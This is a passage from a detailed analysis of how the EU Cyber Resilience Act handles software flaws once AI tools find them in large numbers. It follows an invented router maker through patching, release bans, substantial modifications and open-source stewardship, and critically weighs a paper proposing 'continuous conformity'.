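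A shortage of engineers is much less likely to excuse a longer delay. Under the guidance, cost does not justify the risk that remains in a product, and employing three engineers instead of six is largely a decision about cost. Authorities must consider the size of the company when they set a fine, so a small manufacturer may pay less for the same delay, but the delay would still be an infringement.

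### How much gets fixed

The best recent figures on repair cover the organisations that install patches, not the manufacturers that write them. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than a billion records of detected flaws. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of flaws left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Attackers were already using all of these flaws, so the organisations are unlikely to have thought them unimportant.

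Qualys, a security company that contributed data to the report, found that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, counting only closed cases. But the number of cases rose by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If the shares of 38% and 26% also applied to these cases, organisations closed about a fifth more of them than in the previous year but still left more open. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing.

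For the invented company, the figures mean that a patch protects nobody until the owners install it. Home users are unlikely to do this faster than organisations with security staff. Annex I therefore requires automatic security updates by default where applicable, with a simple way to opt out. For a home router, automatic updates may do more good than writing the patch a week earlier.

AI can speed up writing patches. Sistany cites research systems that produced plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in tests on C and C++ programs, and a vendor that advertises that developers accept 60% to 70% of its tool's suggestions. A patch is "plausible" if it stops the known attack and the program still passes its existing tests, but it may still break something that nobody tests. The research systems were also tested on flaws that somebody had already located and could reproduce, which are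 the easiest to repair.

Sistany argues that better patch-writing cannot solve the problem, because the expensive work is establishing what else a change affects, adapting it to every version still in support, scheduling the release and getting customers to install it. This is plausible for a router with several hardware models, but Sistany knows of no published breakdown of these costs. The argument also depends on AI helping much less with this surrounding work than with the patch. That may not last, since testing a change against five older versions is the kind of repetitive task companies already automate. Getting owners to install an update is harder to automate when they have turned off automatic updates.

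Hurried patches can do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights in many countries. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a small group of customers first. The update added data for detecting attacks rather than repairing a flaw, but a badly tested patch can fail in the same way.

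A faulty update is a particular problem for a router, because if it cuts the internet connection, the router cannot download the correction. Manufacturers usually send an update to a small share of devices first and wait a day or two before sending it to the rest. This delays the fix for most devices, but a manufacturer should have little trouble justifying the delay under a duty that depends on risk, unless criminals are exploiting the flaw at the time.

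### The flaws a company decides to leave

Most discussion of AI and security is about finding or repairing flaws. Sistany's September paper, cited earlier for its rule on counting findings, examines the decision in between, when a company releases a product with flaws it knows about. The paper measures remediation coverage, the number of flaws repaired divided by the number identified. A flaw counts as repaired only if it is gone from the released product, so a workaround does not count. The Commission accepts workarounds as a form of remedy, so a company could comply with the Act and still have low coverage.

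The invented company has identified 240 flaws in Sistany's sense. If its next release repairs the 60 exploitable ones, coverage is 25%. If it repairs the 180 harmless ones instead, coverage is 75%. The plain ratio is therefore higher for the worse decision. Sistany allows the ratio to be calculated within a band of severity, which solves this problem if the company rates its flaws honestly. A company can also raise the ratio by searching less, because finding fewer flaws shrinks the denominator. Sistany says companies should always publish the figure with the scope and settings of their scans, but concedes that the calculation itself doesn't prevent manipulation.

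Sistany thinks the flaws that remain unfixed are more dangerous than their number suggests, because companies tend to do easy repairs first. For example, a company can easily replace an outdated library that its product never uses, but that library was no use to an attacker. Mistakes about which parts of a system should trust each other are harder to correct and much more useful to attackers. Suppose the invented router's cloud service accepted commands from anyone who knew a router's serial number. The company would have to change the cloud service, the phone app and the router's software together, so it could easily postpone the repair. Sistany acknowledges exceptions, since some flaws that are valuable to attackers are easy to fix, such as memory errors in code that reads data from strangers.

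A company's list of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers because somebody has already found, confirmed and rated the flaws on it. An attacker who had only the router's source code would still have to search for them. Reporting under the Act might leave about twenty exploited flaws on ENISA's platform at a time, while the invented company's list has 59 unfixed flaws, with instructions for reproducing each one. Many companies keep such lists in the same system as ordinary bug reports, with the same access rights. Sistany recommends separate access controls, monitoring and rules on how long to keep entries, which a company could introduce without waiting for a regulator.

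Postponing a repair also makes it more expensive, because once the product is on sale, the company has to adapt the repair to older versions and persuade customers to install it. The company gains time when it first postpones the repair, but gains no more by carrying the flaw into the next release. Buyers cannot see the company's list of open flaws, so they cannot choose a competitor with fewer.

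These claims rest on argument, not measurement. No manufacturer publishes its coverage, and Verizon's figures describe different companies making a different decision. The claim that easy repairs come first also need not hold for every company. If the hypothetical company sorts by risk, as the Act requires, dangerous flaws that are hard to fix should move up its list, though they will still take longest to repair.

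Some past judgements that a flaw is harmless should also be reviewed. Security certificates for products such as smartcards can allow known flaws to remain if an attack would take too much time and expertise. Sistany points out that AI reduces both, while the certificates are reviewed only when the product changes or the certificate expires. Similarly, the invented company should reconsider any of its 180 unexploitable flaws that are on the list because an attack would take an expert several weeks. AI changes little for flaws that require an attacker to open the case and solder.

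### Duties that begin with what a company knows

Sistany argues that no rule for manufacturers is triggered by a company's own knowledge of a flaw. The Act's reporting duty is triggered by an attack, and the EU's laws on data protection, the security of important organisations and product liability are triggered by a data breach, a disruption and harm respectively. Sistany's explanation is that outsiders can observe an attack but not what a company's engineers knew, so legislators regulate the visible event or require the company to have a process.

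This claim is right about reporting but too strong about everything else. From December 2027, a manufacturer must document and remedy vulnerabilities it finds itself, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Sistany accepts this but treats it as a duty to have a procedure, which would not require the company to fix any particular flaw. Annex I supports a stricter reading, since it requires manufacturers to remediate vulnerabilities, and the Commission's FAQs apply that requirement to individual flaws, such as the one in the smart home hub. The ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities also depends on what the manufacturer knows. It would be more accurate to say that a manufacturer must act on the vulnerabilities it knows about but need not report them until someone exploits them.

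Sistany's point about visibility still holds. The company writes its own record of flaws, and an authority sees the record only if it asks. A company that gives an authority misleading information risks a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but an authority can't easily tell when an entry is missing.

A US directive shows how a duty can begin with internal knowledge. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to repair flaws in the systems they run. Agencies sort flaws by four criteria:

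- whether the affected system is exposed
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether an attacker could automate the whole attack
- how much damage the attack would do

The agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. It may leave the least urgent flaws until the system's next major upgrade.

The deadline runs from the day CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or the day the agency's own scans record it, whichever is earlier. CISA can enforce the second starting point because agencies already send it their scan results automatically. Those that can't must file reports by hand every two weeks, so CISA would be able to see if an agency scanned less.

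EU authorities have no such view into a manufacturer. The directive also applies to organisations that use products, not to those that make them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the EU could simply copy the rule. An independent record of a manufacturer's findings would have to come from elsewhere, and Sistany mentions auditors, certification schemes, deposits with a third party and purchasing contracts as possible sources. Under the directive, agencies must also review their contracts, which might extend its deadlines to their suppliers without new legislation.

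Sistany also objects that three of the directive's four sorting criteria mainly estimate how likely somebody else is to find and use a flaw. The objection applies equally to EPSS. Such estimates made sense when few people could find deep flaws. When many people have capable AI systems, a deep flaw in a system that is not exposed may rank at the bottom of the list even though an attacker could find and use it. Because the criteria are public, attackers can also work out which flaws organisations are likely to leave unfixed.

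A duty that begins when a company learns of a flaw can also discourage it from looking for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla asked as early as 2004 whether searching for flaws was worthwhile, and Sistany builds on that work to describe such a duty as a tax on looking. If finding a flaw creates work and legal risk, a company can reduce both by finding fewer. A compliance specialist argued the opposite to Sistany, saying that a company has a good reason to repair the flaws it finds because it will have to report within 24 hours if attackers find them first. Sistany accepts that this affects which flaws the company repairs first, but says it does not affect how many it can repair.

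From December 2027, the Act will give manufacturers some reason not to look for flaws, because a flaw they have not found creates no duty to repair. It limits this incentive by requiring effective and regular tests. As AI scans become cheap and routine, a manufacturer that runs none will find it harder to call its tests effective, although no authority has yet said what "effective" requires. Outside researchers also make it harder for a company to remain unaware of flaws. Those who sent findings to the invented company did not need its permission to scan the router, and the company has to deal with any report it receives.

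Sistany proposes testing the theory by checking whether companies find fewer flaws after legislators attach duties to internal knowledge without an independent record. The Act nearly provides such a test. AI will probably keep increasing the total number of findings, so a better measure would be how many flaws manufacturers find in their own products compared with how many outsiders find in the same products, before and after December 2027.

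## Releasing a product when AI keeps finding new flaws

Once the invented router is on sale, its manufacturer can spread most repairs over several months, but it has less freedom before then. From 11 December 2027, Annex I, Part I, point 2(a) of the Act requires products to "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A company that runs an AI scan the week before a launch may therefore find a flaw that stops the launch, though it could have gone ahead if it had never looked.

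### Who has to know, and what counts as exploitable

The Act does not specify whose knowledge makes a flaw "known". In its March draft guidance, the European Commission treats a flaw as known once it appears in a relevant public database, such as the European Vulnerability Database or the CVE list. A flaw may also be known because a researcher reported it privately, the manufacturer's own tests found it, or reliable media covered it prominently.

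Under the database rule, a flaw can count as known to a manufacturer even if nobody in the company has heard of it. VulnCheck's count for 2026 averages about 300 new CVEs a day, so a company can keep up only by using software to check the databases against its software bill of materials. Even then, it can miss a published flaw in a library that the bill of materials leaves out, and that flaw still counts as known on the Commission's reading.

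It is less clear when a privately reported vulnerability counts as known, because the manufacturer has a limited time to confirm the report and the draft doesn't say how many days. If one of the invented company's 1,000 findings arrived yesterday, the company hardly knows of a vulnerability yet, but it will struggle to call a finding unknown after leaving it unread for four months, especially since the sender can prove when it arrived.

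A flaw that nobody has found is not known, however easily an AI system could find it.

Whether a known flaw is exploitable depends on the product in use. The Commission looks at whether the product runs the vulnerable code, what access an attacker needs and whether other safeguards would block the attack. It gives the example of a smartphone whose password check an attacker can skip only by tampering with the hardware, for instance with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that this flaw is not exploitable and sell the phone. The invented company should reassess known flaws for a batch it ships in 2030 rather than rely on its judgements from 2028.

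### The date that counts

The Commission reads "made available" together with Article 13(1), which applies the manufacturer's duty when a product is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU. Read literally, the phrase would cover every sale by every shop. On the Commission's reading, if somebody discovers a flaw in a laptop already on a shop's shelf, the manufacturer has not broken the ban, but may still have to provide an update for the buyer to install as soon as the laptop is switched on.

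Each unit of hardware has its own date of placement on the market, while all copies of a version of downloadable software share one date. A minor update does not change that date. In the draft's example, a customer who buys version 1.0.1 on 30 January 2028 gets a product that counts as placed on the market on 1 January, when the company first offered version 1.0.0.

| Event after 11 December 2027 | Does the ban apply afresh? |
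|---|---|
| A customer downloads a version first offered months ago | No |
| The company releases an update that only repairs flaws | Normally not |
| The company releases a variant with different components or functions | Yes, because it is a distinct product |
| The company substantially modifies the software | Yes |
| A shop sells a router that it has had in stock for a year | No |
| The factory supplies new units of an old model | Yes, for each unit |
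| The company offers a test version, clearly marked as non-compliant, for a limited time | No, under Article 4(3) |

Suppose a manufacturer supplies 10,000 routers in January 2028 and another 5,000 identical ones in January 2030. The second batch has to be free of the exploitable vulnerabilities known in 2030, and it needs its own support period. According to Orrick, the final guidance does not require the manufacturer to redesign a model from before the Act applied if a risk assessment shows its existing security measures are adequate.

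The ban therefore applies once per version to downloadable software, but to every shipment of routers. If an AI scan confirms a serious flaw, a software company can keep offering the same version without breaking the ban, but a router company cannot simply send out its next shipment. This difference is hard to justify by risk, since the downloaded software is as vulnerable as the router. The duty to remedy vulnerabilities without delay narrows the gap, because a company that kept supplying a dangerously flawed version for weeks would have trouble showing that it was remedying the flaw.

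If a flaw is found in routers that are already boxed, it is safer for the manufacturer to unpack them and install the fix than to ship them and have them download it when owners first switch them on. Article 6 offers some support for shipping them unpatched, since it assumes that, where applicable, "the necessary security updates have been installed". But if that were enough, a manufacturer could ship a product with any known flaw for which it had a patch, and little would remain of the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. The condition more plausibly protects manufacturers from customers who neglect their updates.

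### Flaws found just before release

Point 2 of Annex I, Part I, applies its requirements "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The Commission infers from this wording that the ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities also depends on risk. Under its draft, if a flaw turns up in the last days of development, the manufacturer decides whether it can release the product securely or must fix the flaw first, considering how severe and exploitable the flaw is and what harm it could do in use.

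The final guidance keeps this approach, according to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026). The manufacturer weighs the danger of the flaw against any genuine reason to fix it slightly later. For example, a release soon afterwards might fix several flaws together, or an immediate fix might needlessly take a critical system offline. Here too, cost alone does not justify a delay.

This reading is generous to manufacturers. An exploitable vulnerability is by definition one that attackers could use in practice, so a court might hold that once the risk assessment has established this, the manufacturer has nothing left to weigh. A manufacturer that relies on the guidance should use the exception only for borderline flaws.

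Suppose an AI scan at the invented company produces 40 findings on a Friday, three days before the launch of a new router model. At two hours per finding, the three engineers need a little over three working days to check them all. Delaying the launch until Thursday or Friday does the company little harm, and by then it knows which flaws are real. If one of them lets anybody on the internet take over the router, the company has to fix it before launch. If another only lets a logged-in owner crash the settings page, the company can reasonably launch and fix it in the first update.

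With 1,000 findings, the same check would take more than four months, and the next scan would have produced more by then. A company that waited until it had checked every finding would never release a product, so it would have to sort the findings as it does for products already on sale. The guidance doesn't specify how many unchecked findings are too many.

### Whether manufacturers must search with AI

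The ban does not require manufacturers to look for flaws, but Annex I, Part II, point 3 requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. The Act prescribes no test method, so not using AI does not in itself break the law. According to Orrick, however, repeating the same tests unchanged at intervals is not enough under the final guidance. Manufacturers must regularly review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, and test more often where the risk is higher.

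Attackers with AI systems are a new threat. A test suite from 2024 that misses a flaw in a router's settings page is not very effective if a widely available model can find that flaw within an hour. A single AI scan is not enough either. AI models improved so much between early 2025 and 2026 that a company rerunning the 2025 model every year would be repeating an outdated test.

Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operational officer, went further at a conference in Berlin on 19 May 2026. He said that no company has a reason to claim any more that it did not know about a vulnerability, because it can now see the flaw and fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026). He added that companies would probably face litigation because "you should have seen the problem in the first place".

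This statement misdescribes the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, because a company that should have seen a flaw did not necessarily know of it. The legislators recognised the difference. Article 13(21) applies to manufacturers who "know or have reason to believe" that a product does not conform, while point 2(a) says only "known". ENISA also doesn't enforce the Act. The statement is more persuasive as a forecast of how authorities will judge testing, and a civil court deciding on compensation may well ask what a company should have found.

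De Vries also overstated what the tools can do. The systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge missed 14% of the planted flaws. At the time of the speech, only organisations selected by Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since widened access to its strongest models for security work, but it still vets applicants, and a router manufacturer with three engineers might not qualify. Scanners built on less capable models are easier to get.

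For a small firm, searching for flaws with AI costs less than checking and repairing what it finds. Mayoral-Vilches estimates that an AI system's attempt to find a hidden flaw costs around $100, so 200 attempts on the invented router would cost about $20,000. If the scan produced 1,000 findings, checking them would take 2,000 hours, or €100,000 at an assumed €50 an hour, before any repairs. Router makers also often receive drivers from chip suppliers without the source code, which makes the drivers harder to search.

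It would be unreasonable to call a firm's tests ineffective because it did not use a model it could not obtain. But by December 2027, a manufacturer of a product that sits between a family's devices and the internet will find it difficult to defend a testing plan that leaves out tools anyone can buy. A connected lamp might need far less testing. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expected at the same conference that manufacturers would soon want to use AI to remove flaws from their own products, and that a single vulnerability would not automatically mean a break-in.

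The ban also affects when a company searches for flaws. If a software company runs its most thorough AI scan the day after a release rather than the day before, the more flexible handling duty applies to the flaws it finds. Its conformity assessment should still rest on proper tests, but the company can choose how thorough to be, and an authority would struggle to prove why the company chose a particular week. A hardware company gains much less from waiting, because the flaws it finds after the first shipment are already known when it sends the second.

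### When an update counts as a new product

A repair that affects a product's intended purpose or its compliance with Part I of Annex I is a substantial modification. The manufacturer must then treat the repaired product as new and assess its conformity again.

Security updates normally fall outside this definition because they reduce risk. The European Commission's draft guidance lists corrected input checks and disabled network ports as updates that are not substantial modifications. Making two-factor authentication compulsory is also not one if the product already offered the feature or the manufacturer had foreseen it. The invented company's fix for the network name field is also this kind of update.

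The test for a substantial modification is whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes a known attack easier or makes its consequences worse, regardless of the size of the change. In the draft, a small "remember me" login feature is a substantial modification because it stores login tokens that an attacker could steal, a risk the manufacturer had not considered. A large new function may not be one if the original risk assessment already covered it.

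A security update can also be a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or introduces risks that the manufacturer had not assessed. The draft describes a program that encrypts files on the user's own computer. To repair a vulnerability, the manufacturer removes that function and sends all files to its own servers for encryption. In another example, a manufacturer replaces a weak encryption method with one that depends on another company's key management service.

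The invented company could meet this problem if its cloud service accepted commands from anyone who knew a router's serial number. It could block the known attack with a small patch or introduce a proper login system run by an outside provider. The login system is the better repair, but it is more likely to be a substantial modification. A company can reduce this conflict by anticipating such repairs in its first risk assessment, for instance by stating that it may later replace the login system and assessing the risks in advance, though it cannot anticipate everything an AI system will find.

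A new assessment is a bigger burden for routers than for most products. The Act lists routers as "important" products of class I, whose manufacturers may assess conformity themselves only if they apply a harmonised standard. Otherwise they normally need a notified body, an independent organisation that examines the product or the company's quality system. The standards for specific products are due by 31 December 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. If they are late, a substantial modification could mean waiting for a notified body. A manufacturer that updates often can instead have a notified body approve its quality system, which makes later assessments quicker.

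The final guidance limits what a manufacturer must redo after a modification. According to Orrick, the manufacturer need not repeat tests for parts the modification doesn't affect. It must reconsider the support period, but the five years do not automatically start again. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026) had worried that every minor update would restart the period, and welcomed the clarification.

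A company that releases AI-prompted patches every month should not need twelve conformity assessments a year. It does have to record, for each patch, whether it judged the change to be substantial, and it must keep its risk assessment and technical documentation up to date either way.

A backlog is a larger difficulty. Suppose the invented company has 53 exploitable vulnerabilities still awaiting repair, with documented reasons for each delay, when it wants to release a major new version that adds parental controls it has never assessed. Ordinary security updates would not change the date the product was placed on the market. But the new version is a substantial modification and counts as a new product, so the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to all 53. The company must repair them first, justify leaving each one unrepaired under the last-minute balancing test, or drop the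 parental controls. The test suits flaws found in the final week before release better than flaws the company has known about for months.

### Mayoral-Vilches's argument that speed breaks the Act

So far the Act has looked strained but workable. *Certifying Ghosts*, the July 2026 paper by Mayoral-Vilches cited earlier for its cost and benchmark figures, argues that part of the Act no longer works at all. Mayoral-Vilches is affiliated with Alias Robotics, which sells AI-based security tools for robots, including the defence system the paper tests and the kind of product it recommends.

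Mayoral-Vilches observes that the Act certifies a process, and argues that following the process makes a product acceptably safe only if four assumptions are true. The Act states none of them, so Mayoral-Vilches reconstructs them from its rules.

| Premise | How AI undermines it, according to Mayoral-Vilches | Rules that rest on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | AI finds more than people can sort | Risk-based handling; the reporting deadlines | Bend |
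| A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of release | A model can find next week what nobody knew at release | The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities; the one-time conformity assessment; reassessment only after a substantial modification | Break |
| Attacks are distinct and rare enough to notice | Automated attacks become constant, or leave fainter traces | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities only | Break |
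| Repairs keep pace with discovery | Attackers have an exploit before the update arrives | The duty to remedy without delay | Break |

A rule bends if a manufacturer can still satisfy its purpose with more work, and breaks if even a perfect process no longer delivers what the rule promises. The volume of flaws bends rules, because the Act never required companies to fix everything, and they can respond by setting priorities and documenting them. In Mayoral-Vilches's view, speed breaks rules. A camera can pass every check and become easy to attack a week later because somebody released a better AI tool. Only a change to the product triggers a new assessment, so the camera keeps its CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that it complies with EU law. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the rules on coordinated disclosure and the support period bend now and may break later.

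The paper draws on the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Buyers cannot see how secure a product is, so without a reliable signal they will not pay for security and manufacturers will not invest in it. The CE marking is meant to be that signal. Mayoral-Vilches argues that if the marking no longer indicates how secure a product is, it does more harm than having no signal, because buyers trust it.

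The paper also cites the Act's timing. The Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text mentions artificial intelligence only in connection with the AI Act. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because legislators worked on the text until October 2024 and, according to recital 8, they wanted technology-neutral requirements.

### The tests on two robots

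Mayoral-Vilches reports tests on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a Hookii robotic lawn mower to show that defence is possible. An AI system attacked each robot twice, first without protection and then with Alias Robotics' Robot Immune System, which combines a firewall and other conventional defences with an AI agent that watches for and blocks intruders.

| | Humanoid robot | Lawn mower |
|---|---|---|
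| Share of attack objectives achieved, unprotected | 79% | 75% |
| Share achieved with the defence system | 14% | 8% |
| Time until the system noticed the intrusion | Under 8 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| Result | Robot kept working | Mower stopped safely |

With the defence switched on, the attacker never gained control of either robot's safety functions. These differences are large, but the tests provide little evidence on whether the AI agent caused them. The paper compares full protection with none. It includes no test of the firewall and other conventional defences alone, or of robots whose flaws the manufacturer had repaired instead. The system's developer ran the tests, and the paper describes the response times as illustrative.

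It is also a stretch for the paper to call the unprotected robots "conformant", because nobody has assessed either robot under requirements that do not apply until December 2027. The published flaws included keys or passwords shared across a whole fleet, a basic design error that a proper risk assessment should catch. The robots are examples of the neglect of security that the Act is supposed to end.

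Mayoral-Vilches cites broader evidence that defenders can keep up. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained entry in 28.3% of cases. When the organisers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the system running and prevented every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests may be too few to show a difference. In another study, defending agents reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. A more useful finding for small manufacturers is that a model they can run on their own computers did as well as a leading commercial model, though the self-hosted model also comes from Alias Robotics.

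### Continuous conformity

Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous conformity, meaning that a product would have to maintain its conformity over time. An AI agent, supervised by people, would keep attacking the product with the latest methods and report the flaws it found for repair. The certificate would state that the product is being tested and repaired in this way, not that it was secure on the day of release.

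Some of the recommendations need only new guidance. Authorities would judge manufacturers by how well they set priorities, recognise AI tools as a way of meeting the vulnerability-handling duties, and consider partly automated reporting. Others need new law, which would require manufacturers to test their products against a regularly updated official description of what attackers can do. It would also require periodic revalidation of certificates and new assessments whenever the threat changes sharply. Mayoral-Vilches concedes that a defending agent can itself be attacked and that compulsory continuous defence would cost small firms more.

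The Act also makes the manufacturer's vulnerability handling processes a condition of sale, and the manufacturer must keep them running for the whole support period. The argument is therefore not quite right to treat conformity as fixed at a single moment. If a notified body has examined the product's design, it must also periodically audit the manufacturer's vulnerability handling. These duties apply when somebody finds a new flaw in the camera, even if nobody has modified the camera.

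The Act can take attackers' growing abilities into account, although Mayoral-Vilches claims it has no way of doing so. Under the guidance on testing, manufacturers should revise their tests as threats change. Under Article 13(21), a very serious flaw that nobody can remedy may force a recall, even if it was discovered only after release. A product can therefore lose its conformity because of a change in the outside world, but only when the manufacturer or an authority reacts to that change.

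Mayoral-Vilches's argument is stronger on speed. If attackers exploit a flaw before the manufacturer knows of it, a duty to handle vulnerabilities does not help the first victims. The figures on shrinking time-to-exploit support this only for the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit, and a manufacturer can often reduce the risk with a workaround before it has a patch. But a better process cannot fully remove the period when attackers know of a flaw and the manufacturer does not, and attackers' faster AI will lengthen it unless defenders search for flaws first.

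The paper claims that a high volume of flaws strains the Act without making it unworkable. This may be too optimistic, though the evidence against it is weak. An appendix reports that EPSS and CVSS scores fail to predict which flaws attackers exploit fastest, and if companies cannot tell which flaws matter, documenting their priorities will not protect them. But all 1,632 flaws in the data had already been exploited, so the analysis can only compare quick exploitation with slow. It cannot test whether EPSS predicts which flaws attackers will try to exploit at all.

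The CE marking is most like an outdated certificate once the duties to handle vulnerabilities have ended. A distributor may keep selling the January 2028 routers after their five-year support period expires in January 2033. Each box still carries the CE marking, but nobody has to fix a flaw that an AI system finds the next day. Buyers can see the end date if they look for it and understand what it means. Continuous conformity would make a difference here, because the marking would lapse when support ended.

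Before then, much of the proposal is possible under the existing testing duty. The invented company could scan its router with a current model before each shipment and again whenever a much stronger model appears, and keep the results for an authority. Putting a defending agent on the router would be harder because a cheap home router has too little computing power to run one and would have to send data to a remote service. On routers already sold, that new connection could count as a substantial modification and restart the assessment that Mayoral-Vilches considers out of date.

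The official description of attackers' abilities would be the most radical change. Authorities would judge a product by the flaws a current attacker could find, not only by those already found. Manufacturers could then no longer benefit from not looking for flaws, and de Vries's remark would come close to stating the law. But a router that was lawful to ship one day could become unlawful the next because an AI company had released a better model, and a small manufacturer without access to that model could not check its products. The rule would be fair only if the authorities based it on tools that every manufacturer can obtain and gave manufacturers time to catch up after each revision.

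## Open-source software: who is exempt and who does the work

Much of the software in a home router, including the operating system, the web server and many smaller libraries, comes from open-source projects whose developers have never dealt with the manufacturer. These projects let anyone use, change and pass on their code free of charge. The European Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI cites an estimate that 98% of codebases contain open-source software. An AI scan of the invented router will therefore find many flaws in code that the company did not write. The Act requires the company to fix them, but most of the people who wrote the code have no duties under it.

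### Four positions

Under Article 3(48) of the Act, software is open source only if its source code is "openly shared" and its licence lets everyone use, change and redistribute it. According to Orrick, "openly shared" means under the final guidance that the code must be public. If a company gives the code only to paying customers, the software therefore does not count as open source, even if it has an open-source licence.

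Four questions show where a person or organisation stands. The answers can differ for each piece of software.

1. Do they publish the software and have primary control over its development and releases? Someone who only sends in code is a contributor, and the Act does not apply to them.
2. Do they make money from supplying it? If so, they are a manufacturer with all of a manufacturer's duties, unless they are a not-for-profit organisation that spends all earnings after costs on not-for-profit objectives.
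3. If they do not make money from it, are they an individual? An individual who maintains free software has no duties.
4. If they are an organisation, do they support the software on a sustained basis and keep it viable, and is it intended for commercial use, for example in other companies' products? If so, they are an open-source software steward. If not, they have no duties.

Suppose the web server in the invented router uses an open-source compression library. The library could involve people in all four positions:

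| Position | Invented example | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | A student who sends the library a faster routine | None |
| Maintainer of free software | The volunteer who publishes the library and decides what goes into each release | None |
| Steward | A foundation that hosts the library's code and pays an engineer to work on it | Article 24 |
| Manufacturer | A company that sells its own edition of the library, and the router company | Articles 13 and 14 in full |

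Responsibility for open-source software depends first on who controls it, not on who did the most work. In its March draft guidance, the European Commission says that permission to change the code directly is not enough to make somebody responsible for it. A programmer who wrote half of a library but has no say over its releases is still only a contributor. Hosting software does not by itself make a website responsible for it (recital 20).

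### When free software counts as a product

The second question is the hardest, because open-source projects raise money in many ways. The draft guidance works through these cases:

| What the publisher does | Is the software placed on the market? |
|---|---|
| Charges for the software or for some of its features | Yes |
| Sells one version and gives away an almost identical "community" version | Only the paid version |
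| Gives away a VPN app and sells access to extra servers through it | Yes |
| Gives away a fitness app but requires personal data for advertising | Yes |
| Gives away a tool and separately offers paid training | No |
| Sells an edition that includes technical support | Yes |
| Asks for voluntary donations | Normally not |
| Reserves security updates for donors | Yes |
| Accepts a company's money to add a feature, then publishes it for everyone | No |

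The final guidance keeps the main tests, according to Orrick. Open Source For You, a trade magazine, likewise reports that paid enterprise editions and effectively compulsory donations bring a project under the Act.

A company that offers paid and free versions of its software is the manufacturer of the paid version and may be the steward of the free one, even if the code is nearly the same. If an AI system finds a flaw in the shared code, the company must repair the paid version. As steward of the free version, it only needs a policy that encourages repair, though it would have little reason to withhold a fix it had already written. An individual who publishes both versions has no duties for the free one.

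Under the Commission's guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed the product's costs, which can include a maintainer's reasonable living expenses. The guidance relies on Recital 15 of the Act, which mentions donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity but adds that accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. Donations do count as a price if users in practice have to donate to get the software or its updates, if donors receive contractual benefits, or if the publisher has organised the donations to generate profit systematically.

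These rules protect a volunteer who accepts money for dealing with vulnerabilities found by AI. Under the draft, accepting grants, sponsorship or bug bounties does not in itself count as placing software on the market.

### What a steward must do, and from when

The European Commission describes the rules for stewards as light-touch. Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective vulnerability handling and voluntary reporting. The steward must cooperate with market surveillance authorities and show them the policy when they make a reasoned request. It does not have to fix flaws, test the software or support it for five years. It may not put the CE marking on the software, and authorities cannot fine it.

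A steward must also report some attacks, depending on the support it gives. The draft guidance distinguishes these cases:

- A steward that only manages a project's brand, events or donations does not have to report anything. If it hears that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it should tell the maintainers.
- A steward that provides infrastructure, such as code hosting or the keys used to sign releases, must report severe incidents that affect those systems and inform users where appropriate.
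- A steward that takes part in development, for example by employing programmers, must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

Article 24(3) refers to the paragraphs of Article 14 that create the reporting duties, but not to those that set the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. ENISA still applies the deadlines to stewards, which is probably right because the omitted paragraphs set out how to make the required reports.

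ENISA's pages leave some doubt about when stewards must start reporting. Its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* gives 11 September 2026 as the date for manufacturers, then says the Act "also requires" stewards to report, without giving another date. ENISA's FAQ of 15 October says stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027, and its platform page says stewards will report "once applicable".

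The FAQ is correct. Article 71(2) brings forward Article 14, which applies to manufacturers, and the Act defines a steward as someone other than a manufacturer. Stewards have to report only because Article 24(3) extends the duty to them, and Article 24 does not apply until December 2027. Recital 126 could mislead because it says "the reporting obligations" start in September 2026 without specifying whose, but a recital cannot change the date in an article. Until December 2027, a foundation that is only a steward does not have to report a break-in to its code-hosting servers under the Act. If it also sells a product of its own, it has a manufacturer's reporting duties for that product from September 2026.

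### What a manufacturer owes for code it did not write

A manufacturer that builds an open-source library into a product is not responsible for making the library itself comply with the Act, according to Orrick. But its product must comply, including the part that contains the library. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" when they integrate other people's components, and Article 13(6) sets out what they must do when they find a vulnerability in one. Both provisions apply from 11 December 2027.

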